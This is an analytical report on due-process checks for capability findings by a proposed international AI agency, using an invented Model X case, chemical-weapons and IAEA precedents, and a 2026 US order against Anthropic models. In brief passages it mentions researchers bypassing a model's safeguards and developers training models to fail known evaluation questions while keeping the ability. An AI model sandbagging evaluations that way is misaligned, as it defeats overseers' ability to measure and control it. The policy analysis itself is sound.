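# Checks on an International AI Agency's Capability Findings: Published Reasons, Scientific Review, Reply and Appeal

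## What a capability finding is and why staff judgment needs checks

An international AI agency would be an organization through which states jointly oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. No such agency exists, but there are many proposals. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists an IAEA-style oversight body among the mechanisms that proposals borrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches an agency that would both monitor safeguards and distribute the benefits of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis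 et al., 2025) sets out a full treaty.

The staff of an international AI agency would eventually have to state whether a particular AI system can do something dangerous. A capability finding is a formal conclusion that an AI system can, or cannot, do something that matters under an agreement. The assessed party is the state or developer whose system is at issue.

Organizations like the IAEA divide their work between a secretariat and a political council. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general, and it inspects, tests and reports. The council consists of state representatives, who supervise the secretariat and decide what to do about its reports. It is called the Board of Governors at the IAEA and the Executive Council at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons. In theory, the staff establish facts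 and leave the consequences to the states. Capability findings fit this division badly because they depend so much on choices the staff make.

### From a test to a legal consequence

Suppose an agreement restricts models that help people make biological weapons. Testers cannot give participants pathogens, so they pick a harmless task that requires similar skills. Someone has to decide which skills those are, who the participants should be, how long they get, and what the comparison group may use, such as textbooks, a search engine or last year's chatbot. Each choice affects the result. For example, if the comparison group can use a good older model, it will do better, and the new model will seem to help less.

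Testers also try to draw out the best performance an AI system can give, which is called elicitation. They can write better instructions, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on the task. This work has no natural stopping point. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical measure. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore means that a particular team, with a particular budget, did not get it to do so.

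Even the test results depend on judgment, because scorers must decide how to count near misses and dropouts, and statisticians must choose a method. Staff must then infer from the stand-in task what could happen in the real world. The data cannot show whether success at a harmless protocol in a supervised laboratory predicts success at a dangerous one in a garage, and specialists may disagree about this in good faith. Finally, someone must compare the conclusion with the treaty's wording and decide whether a legal consequence follows, such as a pause in training or a ban on release.

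Drafters try to avoid this difficulty by setting numerical limits. Belfield writes that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but that people often discover capabilities only after a system is trained or even deployed, so governments use training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) as a proxy. Scher and colleagues give the same reason for their compute limits. They add that quantitative caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative words, and point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A compute limit does spare inspectors much argument, but somebody still has to decide where to set it and when to move it, and the evidence for that comes from capability tests.

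### The Model X case

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an agency is examining Model X. The treaty restricts any model that gives novices "substantial help" with dangerous biology, but it does not define that phrase. The staff recruit 120 novices and give them a harmless stand-in task. Of the 60 who work with Model X, 28 succeed, compared with 17 of the 60 who work without it.

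The success rates are 46.7% and 28.3%, a difference of about 18 percentage points. With groups this small, luck could account for a good deal of that. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.467 × 0.533 / 60 + 0.283 × 0.717 / 60) ≈ 0.087,

or 8.7 points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 1 to 35 points. If the agency repeated the experiment many times, intervals built this way would contain the true difference about 95 times in a hundred. At the low end Model X hardly helps anyone. At the high end it turns one more novice in three from failure to success.

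Even a finding that Model X helps at all depends on a convention. The ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would have a 4% probability if the model made no difference. The same test with a common correction for small samples gives 0.06. The customary cut-off is 0.05, so competent statisticians could disagree about whether to report a significant effect.

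Even if everyone accepts that there is some effect, the agency must still decide how large an effect counts as "substantial". If we start with no prior opinion about the size of the effect and use the same normal approximation, there is about an 83% chance that the true difference is above 10 points and about a 42% chance that it is above 20. Either threshold is a defensible reading of the treaty. Testing ten times as many novices, with the same success rates, would narrow the interval to roughly 13 to 24 points, but the agency would still have to decide whether 18 points is "substantial".

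The agency also needs a standard of proof, meaning how sure it must be before it states a finding. That depends on what the errors cost. Write F for the cost of a false alarm (restricting a model that gives no substantial help), M for the cost of a missed danger, and p for the probability that the help is substantial. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the staff should restrict the model when p is above 50%. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, they should restrict it when p is above about 9%. With the line at 20 points, p is 42%, so the staff would clear Model X under the first ratio and restrict it under the second, using the same data. The experiment doesn't determine the line or the ratio. Both are policy judgments that nobody has made in advance in the invented treaty, so whoever writes the finding has to make them.

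After a false alarm, the developer loses months of work and revenue, the public loses whatever good the model would have done, in medicine for instance, and the agency loses some credibility with the next state it asks to comply. A missed danger could kill people, and the harm may be irreversible, since nobody can recall a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are already public. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about models released before their treaty takes effect. The greater harm from a missed danger is a serious argument for a low standard of proof. But an agency that applied a very low standard to every new model would often be wrong in public, and the states it depended on for access might stop granting it.

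The errors also differ in who complains. A developer harmed by a false alarm has lawyers and will object the same day, but the people who will be harmed by a missed danger do not know it yet, so they have no reason to object.

### What one draft treaty provides

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is useful here because few proposals include actual treaty language. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would likely cause human extinction. Their fifteen articles would halt progress towards such AI. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. A secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system under a Director-General. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China,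 would supervise it.

The capability finding appears in a single sentence of Article IV. If monitoring of a permitted training run indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the secretariat may order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it judges that continuing is safe. The article does not define "worrisome", set a standard of proof, or limit how long a pause can last.

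Elsewhere, the draft lets the Director-General immediately change the compute limits, the size at which a chip cluster is monitored, or the boundaries of forbidden research when delay would pose a security risk. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. An order stopping one company's training run has no such expiry date, although it may well rest on weaker evidence.

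The main check on the staff is political, since each member of the Executive Council may veto the secretariat's decisions. The United States or China could therefore lift a pause on a run in its own territory, whatever the tests had shown. Any other state would need one of the two to act for it. This means a government with a stake in the outcome can override a sound finding, while a state with no ally on the council can be left subject to a weak one.

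The dispute process is open only to parties to the agreement, so a developer cannot start it. A state with a concern about another state's conduct notifies that state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If that fails, the Executive Council may adjudicate. The dispute article covers the implementation of the agreement generally, so a state can also raise a concern about the secretariat's work. But the deadlines bind only a state that receives a complaint, so the secretariat has no deadline for answering.

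A reading of the full text for the usual procedural safeguards turns up little:

| Safeguard | For a pause over "worrisome" capabilities | Nearest provision elsewhere in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | None | A public statement for each "Protective Action"; a rationale for proposed amendments |
| Right to see and answer a draft finding | None | Clarification between states in a dispute; staff answers to questions about the limits of restricted research |
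| Outside scientific review | None | A conference every three years on how the whole agreement is working |
| Review of the decision | Veto by a council member | Council review of whether a Protective Action was necessary and proportionate |

Protective Actions are measures that one state takes to stop another from building superintelligence, up to sabotage and air strikes. A government that bombed a data centre would have to explain to the public its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, whereas the agency's staff could pause a training run without having to explain their decision to anyone.

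Secrecy widens the gap. Under Article XIII, the secretariat's own officials carry out the evaluations, and the secretariat may give parties a summary of the results. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft states that "details are secret by default", though the Director-General may release them if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But Article X requires the secretariat to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An assessed party outside those two countries could therefore face a finding without seeing the evidence that both council members had read.

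The absence of these safeguards from the draft does not show that Scher and colleagues rejected them. They offer the text as an illustration, leave much to unwritten annexes, and expect negotiators to rework it. In their notes on amendments, they warn that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions if left unchecked. They also have a reason to leave the staff free to act, since they want decisions within hours or days so that states will wait for a ruling before resorting to force. Every safeguard in the table takes time, and a training run can continue while experts exchange comments. This is a good reason to let the staff pause a run before any review, but a weaker reason never to require an explanation afterwards.

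### Global administrative law

Lawyers have met this problem in other fields. When a national ministry revokes a licence, the holder can usually demand a hearing, written reasons and a review by a court. People often have none of these protections when an international body makes a comparable decision. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) named the rules that were developing to fill this gap "global administrative law". They define it as the mechanisms, principles and practices that promote the accountability of bodies that regulate across borders, in particular by holding them to standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and by providing effective review.

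In their account, it began when governments found that they could not deal with problems such as bank failures, pollution or terrorist finance on their own, and moved many decisions to international organizations and networks of officials. Those bodies then filled in the details of the rules and applied them without direct control by any parliament or court. In response to this "accountability deficit", national institutions tried to extend domestic law to international decisions, and international bodies began to adopt their own procedures, partly to fend off critics.

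Some of the cases Kingsbury and colleagues collect show the principles in use. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal opportunity to be heard. The World Bank set up an Inspection Panel to which people affected by its projects can complain that the bank has broken its own policies. The panel reports and recommends, but cannot stop a project. Anti-doping rules in sport require officials to give a written, reasoned decision before they act against an athlete, who can then appeal to a specialized court, and these procedural rights are firmer than those a state would have under the draft AI treaty.

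These principles would not automatically apply to an AI agency. Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that treaties seldom address the procedure of international bodies, that practice is scattered, and that bodies other than courts and tribunals have little established practice of giving reasons. Domestic law also tends to relax its standards for national security, and Kingsbury and colleagues leave open how far international bodies should do the same. The UN Security Council applies only minimal standards of participation, reasons and review when it freezes the assets of suspected terrorists. Arms control, the field closest to an AI agreement, has traditionally relied on bargains between states. So drafters who want these checks on capability findings will have to write them into the treaty.

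A body is not exempt from such principles just because its work is urgent. Kingsbury and Casini's *Global Administrative Law Dimensions of International Organizations Law* applies them to emergency actions by international organizations, and argues that they can make contentious but useful work more effective and legitimate as well as expose bad practice. Whether good procedure makes governments more willing to accept an unwelcome decision is an empirical question that the argument does not settle.

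Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the whole enterprise. Critics regard the present international institutions as instruments of the rich industrial states. They argue that adding hearings and reasons does little about the injustice, while it gives the institutions legitimacy they have not earned and makes them harder to replace. The procedures may even deepen the inequality, because the states and firms with the best lawyers will use them most. A related complaint is that the procedures are modeled on European and American law and rest on liberal assumptions that other societies do not share. Kingsbury and colleagues answer that more accountable institutions might in time give power to those now excluded, and that describing global governance as administration gives resistance a clearer target. They do not claim to have won the argument, which they call a version of the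 old quarrel between reformers and revolutionaries, with both sides probably right in some way.

The objection is a serious one for an AI agency modeled on the 2025 draft. If two governments control the council and see all the evidence, a well-written statement of reasons will not change who decides, and it could make a decision with strategic motives look scientific. But a government shut out of the council is worse off without the statement, because it then has nothing for its own scientists to examine. The critics' point is an argument against procedures that can never change an outcome, so a check on capability findings should give somebody a way to get a wrong finding corrected.

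### What an agency owes to states and to developers

"The assessed party" can be a state or a developer. A state joins the treaty, consents to its limits, and may sit on the council or lobby its members, while a developer does not sign the treaty. In the classical view, an international body deals only with the state, which regulates the company under its own law, and any complaint belongs in that country's courts. Kingsbury and colleagues think this view is out of date in many fields because the rules are now really aimed at firms and individuals. An order to pause a training run, for example, would go through a government but stop a particular company's work.

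States and developers have different grounds for their claims. A state can insist that the secretariat stay within the powers that states delegated to it. This argument doesn't depend on a shared belief in individual rights, so very different governments can accept it, and it suits a field like arms control. A developer's claim rests on the idea that nobody should suffer a serious official penalty without a hearing, reasons and an independent review, whichever authority imposes it. Kingsbury and colleagues warn that such liberal premises will not be accepted everywhere. An agency that answered to both the United States and China could probably agree on procedural rights for states sooner than for companies.

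One solution is to let the state speak for its developer, but the Security Council's sanctions show the weakness of this approach. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent, whose assets the Council had ordered frozen, argued before a European court that they were on the sanctions list by mistake and had received no due process. The court refused them provisional relief. Soon afterwards the sanctions committee removed two of them and created a procedure for requesting removal, but a listed person had to go through a government. Kingsbury and colleagues call this arrangement "highly problematic" because the people on the list have no procedural rights of their own.

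In the invented Model X case, the developer knows how the model was built and could tell whether the testers had set it up properly, but its government has the standing to object. Their interests may differ. The government might let the finding stand in return for a concession elsewhere, or contest a sound finding to protect a national champion. The developer might withhold from its own government the trade secrets that would prove the testers wrong. These are reasons to give the developer a direct chance to correct technical errors, while leaving objections about the agency's powers to the state.

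Neither of them represents people in other countries who would be harmed if Model X were dangerous and the agency cleared it. Kingsbury and colleagues accept that third parties affected by a decision may also have rights. If only assessed parties can start the checks, the checks will catch false alarms but not missed dangers.

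## Published reasons: what a reasoned finding must contain

A decision-maker with a duty to give reasons must state what it decided, what evidence it relied on, and how that evidence led to the decision. Publishing the statement also helps people who have no right to file a complaint. Scientists in a third country may be unable to appeal against a finding that clears a dangerous model, but they can read the grounds for it and point out a mistake.

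### The duty in international law

Many national legal systems require officials to give reasons for their decisions, and the European Union's treaties impose the same duty on EU institutions. In international law, the duty exists only in some areas. Hepburn's *The Duty to Give Reasons for Administrative Decisions in International Law* (2012) examined rulings on trade, foreign investment and human rights, and found that they were few and not coherent as a whole. Judges and arbitrators tended to agree that the duty was desirable but disagreed about its purpose, even within a single field.

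The trade rulings are the closest parallel to a capability finding because they concern technical judgments. Under WTO rules, a country may temporarily restrict imports if its investigators find that a surge of them is seriously injuring a domestic industry. The United States restricted steel imports on this ground in 2002. The next year the WTO's appeal body ruled against it, largely because the American investigators had not adequately explained how the facts supported their conclusions. The appeal judges held that the investigators had to show their reasoning, and that a reviewing panel should not have to supply it. They did not decide for themselves what had harmed the steelmakers.

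The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2008 in a case about an Armenian television company. A licensing commission had repeatedly rejected the company's bids without explaining why, and the court held that such a procedure gave too little protection against arbitrary interference with free expression.

In both cases an international tribunal was examining a government's reasons. Such rulings do not establish that an international secretariat must give reasons.

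### A restriction without published reasons

A recent American case shows what happens when a government restricts an AI model without explaining why. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company said the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts".

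Explanations came later and from different people. Two days after the order, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. The government then lifted the controls. *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) summarizes the company's 1 July account, in which the order followed the government's discovery of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The most specific public explanation therefore came from Anthropic, which had an interest in how people understood the order.

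These explanations imply different remedies. If the problem was a way around the safeguards, the developer could fix it and an outsider could test the fix. If the problem was the developer's conduct, the developer would have to change how it handles reports of vulnerabilities. If officials thought the model's underlying abilities were too dangerous for foreigners to use, neither remedy would have been enough. The public cannot tell which problem the government considered solved when it lifted the controls.

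The silence also led people to guess at officials' motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and were using the law against a company they had been feuding with for almost a year. The suspicion may be wrong, but a published technical case would have given readers something to weigh against it.

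The rules for later cases stayed secret too. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Without that information, a developer has little idea how to avoid another order.

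### Arguments for and against giving reasons

Supporters of the duty expect it to improve decisions, because someone who has to write down each step is more likely to notice a missing one. In the invented Model X case, a staff member who only has to vote can call the model's help "substantial" without asking how many percentage points that means, while one who has to write the finding must pick a number. Others can then see that choice, though it may still be a poor one, since people are skilled at finding arguments for what they already believe.

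Reasons also give an assessed party something to challenge. In the steel case, the exporting countries only had to show that the published explanation did not support the restriction. They did not have to prove that imports were harmless, which would have been hard to do from outside.

Whether reasons make states accept a finding is less certain. The June 2026 order shows that people suspect bad motives when a government stays silent, but it doesn't show that they would have trusted an explanation.

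However, a regulator that must justify every decision at length may fall behind the technology, and staff who expect lawyers to scrutinize each sentence may write defensively or avoid deciding. These risks depend on how much explanation the rules demand. An American official gave a reporter a reason within two days, so the government could have included a paragraph of explanation in the directive. An agency could include a similar paragraph when it orders an urgent pause and publish its full reasoning later.

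Officials can also decide first and write the reasons afterwards, and nobody can reliably detect this from a well-written text. An agency can make this practice harder by fixing the question, the threshold and the standard of proof in a dated document before it sees any results. Even insincere reasons have some value, because they commit the agency. If the staff write that a 10-point gain is "substantial" for Model X, they will have trouble explaining why the same gain is trivial in a more powerful state's model.

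Some expert judgment is also hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may be right that success at one laboratory task predicts success at another without being able to explain why. A strict duty to explain could lead staff to rely on whatever is easiest to count. The agency can reduce this risk by letting specialists give an unexplained judgment, as long as the finding labels it as such, attaches a probability and records who disagreed. Over several years, the agency could compare those probabilities with what happened and learn whose judgment deserves weight.

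### A model from chemical weapons

Reports by the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team show how detailed a published finding can be. Member states created the team through a June 2018 decision to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A separate Fact-Finding Mission first determines whether an attack took place. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team examined a release of chlorine gas at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 that injured 35 named people and killed nobody. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinder.

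The team establishes facts. It has no authority to convict anyone or to make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2026). It can conclude that a particular unit dropped a cylinder, but the political bodies decide on non-compliance and what should follow. An AI agency's staff could likewise report how much a model helped novices and leave the council to decide on any breach and penalty, although someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantial".

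For Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and considered data from 13 samples, 12 of which it had taken from the cylinder. It also engaged nine outside specialists. These totals do not show that the conclusion is right, since thousands of files can all support a wrong conclusion. The report's treatment of rival explanations is more persuasive.

Syria's former government had denied using chemical weapons, and one theory was that its opponents had staged the attack. The team wrote down four scenarios. In the first, someone released a chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. In the second, nobody used a chemical weapon, and people placed an empty commercial cylinder and pretended to be ill. The third was delivery by air, and the fourth was any other form of delivery. The team then looked for traces that would distinguish one scenario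 from another.

Part of a broken brass valve remained in the cylinder's neck. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that its broken surface was red-brown. Chlorine gas removes zinc from yellow brass and leaves copper, which would explain the colour, but a forger might have used another chemical to produce it. So a forensic laboratory exposed similar brass to several chemicals. Chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in 24 hours.

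The colour also helped to date the exposure. Photographs of a cylinder from a later attack, at Saraqib, showed that a similar surface had visibly changed after 14 days. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other reported chlorine attack nearby at the right time from which someone could have taken the cylinder. The paint also contained a chlorinated fatty acid, a marker of exposure to chlorine. Its level was 21 times higher at the base of the neck than on the body, as expected if gas had escaped from the top.

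Someone might still have pushed a full cylinder off the side of the valley. A ballistics expert used simulations to estimate that the cylinder had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres per second. The valley's ridge is only 20 to 30 metres above its floor. If we ignore air resistance, an object that falls from a height h lands at a speed of

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 30 metres gives a speed of only 24 metres per second. To reach 120, the cylinder would have to fall about 730 metres. The team's own simulations, more than 40,000 of them, gave a minimum height of 800 metres for a slow helicopter and 550 metres for a fast one. Because the team published the speed and the heights, anyone who remembers some school physics can check that the argument is roughly right.

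The simulations were also consistent with a low, fast aeroplane, so the team could not use physics to rule one out. It relied instead on 20 witnesses who had seen or heard a helicopter, and on the terrain, which would have forced an aeroplane onto a path that did not match what they described.

Readers must take other parts of the argument more on trust. The ballistics expert judged that faking the damage would have been "exceedingly complex", which an outsider cannot check in the same way. To find where the helicopter came from, the team began with 13 airbases and gave specific grounds for excluding nine. In its summary of the findings, the team bases its choice of Hama from the remaining four on specialists, witnesses and "the totality of the information", without explaining why it excluded each of the other three. The team also notes that the attack fits a pattern in its own earlier findings,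 but a government that rejected those findings has no reason to find this persuasive.

The team disclosed that it never visited Kafr Zeita, because the former government refused access and, after that government fell in December 2024, security and logistical problems prevented a visit. It also disclosed that it could not establish who had ordered this particular attack. These admissions make the finding narrower and easier to defend.

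### How sure the agency has to be

The team states its conclusions on "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for international fact-finding missions. It is one of several standards that lawyers use:

| Standard of proof | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Enough reliable information for a prudent person to believe the claim | Arrest warrants, fact-finding missions |
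| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is much more likely true than false | Some serious civil claims, such as fraud |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | Criminal convictions |

Russia objected to the standard after the team's first report, which blamed Syria's air force for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. In *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020), a paper for the OPCW's Executive Council, Russia argued that the words "there are reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators could not reach an unequivocal conclusion.

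The first report, published two months before the Russian paper, already contained a reply in substance. OPCW (2020) defined the standard as a sufficient and reliable body of information that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. The team pointed out that other commissions of inquiry use the same standard, and that the International Criminal Court requires reasonable grounds before it issues an arrest warrant. The team was preparing facts for other bodies to judge and had no power to convict anyone.

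This is a good answer to the charge that the wording reveals a failure. The secretariat had told member states in June 2019, before the team reached any conclusions, what degree of certainty it would use. But Russia's objection exposes an ambiguity. "Reasonable grounds" is a minimum, so a reader cannot tell whether the evidence barely met the standard or far exceeded it. Elsewhere in the first report, the team described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach, which is a much stronger claim. An AI agency could avoid this confusion by stating both the standard it had to meet and how confident it is.

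The comparison with an arrest warrant also has a limit. A low standard is acceptable for an arrest because a court will later apply a higher one. If a capability finding led directly to a permanent ban, there might be no later stage with a higher standard. A standard of reasonable grounds would therefore be easier to defend for a short pause than for a lasting restriction.

The threshold from the previous section, F / (F + M), helps to explain these differences. It weighs the harm of a false alarm (F) against the harm of a missed danger (M). Civil courts treat the two errors as about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%. An old maxim of criminal law is that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as making a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a missed danger is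 instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, as may be the case for a dangerous AI model, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

An agency that restricted models at a 9% chance of substantial help would be restricting models it believed were probably safe. That might be sensible, but the staff should not write that such a model is dangerous. They could report the chance as 9% or 20%, and the treaty could let the council restrict the model on that basis. Otherwise the staff will be tempted to exaggerate the evidence to justify a precaution.

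Most of Russia's paper concerned details, and the published reasons gave Russia many to examine. It compared the team's account of a crater with the dimensions a witness had given to the Fact-Finding Mission. It asked why the mission had mentioned two helicopters and four cylinders in the attack of 25 March, and the team only one of each. It also quoted the team's admission that no single chemical unequivocally indicated the use of chlorine gas. Russia was allied with the accused, and its paper calls the report biased and politically motivated, but several of its questions deserved an answer.

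The chemistry was stronger by the time of the Kafr Zeita report. The team had commissioned research to find a marker of chlorine exposure in paint, and had tested whether bleach or acid could affect brass in the same way as chlorine. This work addressed a weakness that the first report had made public, whether or not Russia's criticism prompted it.

### Reasons for an accusation and for a clearance

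The IAEA explains some of its conclusions in detail and others hardly at all. In November 2024 its Board asked for a comprehensive report on Iran, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe 22 pages that cover four undeclared sites one by one.

The agency concluded that Iran had used natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. It traced the metal to a batch of about 10 kilograms from a laboratory elsewhere. It could not determine whether the uranium had since been used up, had been mixed with declared material, or was still missing. For Marivan, the agency assessed that four explosive tests had used full-scale implosion systems, and that Iran had planned a further test with nuclear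 material. It had no information on whether that test took place.

Each part of the agency's report on Iran separates what the agency had concluded from what it could not find out. For example, the agency listed the equipment that Iran had moved from Varamin, a small uranium conversion plant, to Turquz-Abad, a warehouse in Tehran. Satellite images showed containers coming and going at the warehouse between 2010 and 2018. But the agency did not know whether Iran had built a larger plant to follow Varamin, or where the material from the warehouse was now.

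Readers drew opposite policy conclusions from the IAEA's report on Iran. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, and criticized the agency for leaving out most of the other sites in Iran's former weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* warned that even a justified censure could wreck negotiations, and stressed the agency's statement that it had "no credible indications" of a current undeclared programme of this kind. Yet both groups accepted that Iran had broken its obligations at the sites the report covered, so they could debate how to respond without first disputing what had happened. Iran disputed the findings in a written answer, and the Board then voted on them.

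The IAEA gives much less explanation for its most favourable verdict. Each year it draws a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in more than seventy states. These states have accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The public statement lists the states and describes the general basis for the conclusion, but the agency keeps its detailed evaluation of each state confidential.

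Governments rarely complain about this, because a state that has been cleared does not want to reopen the finding, even though a wrong clearance could endanger its neighbours.

States did object when the method behind these judgments seemed to be changing. Inspectors had traditionally worked facility by facility, using much the same criteria for similar plants in every country. Under the IAEA's "state-level concept", the secretariat considers a state as a whole, uses all the information available about it, and concentrates on how that state could plausibly obtain material for a weapon. It had worked this way for some years in states with a broader conclusion. When it prepared to extend the approach to other states, Russia and several other governments protested in 2012 that they had not been told clearly what it involved. They worried that the staff would treat states differently for political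 reasons or rely on intelligence from a state's rivals.

The Director General explained the concept in a report to the Board in August 2013, but many critics were unsatisfied. After further meetings with member states, he issued a much longer document in August 2014. In it, he listed the factors that could justify treating states differently, such as a state's type of fuel cycle and the agency's experience of working there, and gave assurances that the concept created no new legal obligations. The Board took note of the document that September, and the dispute eased, although Russia kept some doubts.

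The governments in this dispute wanted the secretariat to explain how it would reach its judgments, even if it could not publish the evidence on each country. An AI agency should expect the same demand and would do well to publish its testing method before the first contested case.

### The parts of a capability finding

A reasoned capability finding should begin by stating the exact question, including the version of the model, the people it might help and the tools they could use instead. The June 2026 order shows how much confusion results when nobody knows whether the problem is the model's abilities, its safeguards or its developer. The finding should then state the standard of proof and the staff's confidence separately, for the reason Russia's objection brought out. It should set out the evidence, including results that point the other way, and explain how the staff tested rival explanations.

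A reasoned finding must also explain how staff elicited the model's capabilities, because a model's test results depend on how it is prompted. The chemical weapons cases offer no precedent for this, since physical evidence such as a gas cylinder doesn't change with the questions investigators ask. If staff find that a model can do something dangerous, weak elicitation means only that they may have underestimated the danger. If they find that it cannot, weak elicitation may have missed the capability, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the effort they made to elicit it.

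Finally, the finding should list what would change it. The Kafr Zeita findings do not include such a list, so readers have to work it out from the argument. The list is more important for an AI model, because developers can alter the model and new prompting methods can appear at any time.

Here is a short finding for the invented Model X case. The trial results come from the previous section, and all other details are also invented.

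> 1. We asked whether Model X, in the version its developer submitted, gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology, compared with textbooks and a search engine. The treaty does not define "substantial", so before the trial we set the threshold at 10 percentage points, or one extra success for every ten novices.
>
> 2. To find that it does, we required a probability above 50%. This treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally serious.
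>
> 3. On a harmless stand-in task, 28 of 60 novices succeeded with Model X and 17 of 60 succeeded without it. The difference is 18 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 35.
>
> 4. Two engineers spent three weeks preparing instructions and tools for the novices who used Model X. We did not train the model further. A greater effort might have produced a larger gain.
>
> 5. We considered whether abler novices, biased scoring or luck could explain the difference. We assigned the novices at random, and the scorers did not know who had used Model X. Two of the 28 successes with Model X were borderline, and one scorer would have failed them. Luck remains a possibility, and we put the chance that the true gain exceeds 10 points at 83%.
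>
> 6. Our biologists judge that, if the true gain exceeds 10 points, there is a 70% chance of a substantial gain on dangerous tasks as well. Their individual estimates ranged from 50% to 85%, and they could not fully explain their reasoning. Multiplying 83% by 70% gives a probability of about 58%.
>
> 7. We therefore find that Model X gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology. We make no finding that any state has broken the treaty.
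>
> 8. We would withdraw this finding if a larger trial showed a gain below 10 points, if better evidence lowered the biologists' estimate below 60%, or if the developer removed the dangerous ability. We would test again if the tools already available to novices improved.

The probability in paragraph 6 is 0.83 × 0.70 ≈ 0.58. This is slightly too low because it leaves out the chance that Model X helps with dangerous tasks even though its true gain on the stand-in task is below 10 points. The error matters much less than the judgments disclosed in the finding.

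If the scorers had failed the two near misses, the result would have been 26 successes against 17. The chance of a true gain above 10 points would have fallen to about 72%, and the overall probability to about 50%. The developer therefore has good reason to ask for the scoring records for the two near misses. It could also question the biologists' estimate, since an estimate below about 60% would reverse the finding, or argue that "substantial" should mean 20 points, which would make the probability 0.42 × 0.70, or about 29%.

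A government that feared the model would start with paragraph 2 instead. It could argue that a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, and all these results are above the 9% threshold.

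## Evidence that cannot be published

The eight short paragraphs explaining the invented Model X finding left out the instructions the engineers wrote, the details of the laboratory task, and the biologists' views on which dangerous tasks resemble that task. An agency would have good reason to keep some of this material from the public, and some even from the developer.

### Four reasons for secrecy

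Publishing some results in full would help people cause the harm that the treaty is meant to limit. For example, engineers might discover instructions that get round a model's refusals, or see the model correct a mistake that often ruins cultures of a dangerous pathogen.

Test questions become less useful once people know them. A developer could train a model to fail those questions while keeping the underlying ability. A developer could also train a model on the answers, even by accident, because published questions end up in the web text that later models learn from.

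Trade secrets are another reason to withhold evidence. To explain how they tested a model, staff may have to describe its source code or training. The developer already knows these details and only wants to keep them from competitors. But if the comparison group used a rival company's model, the file will also contain secrets that the developer should not see.

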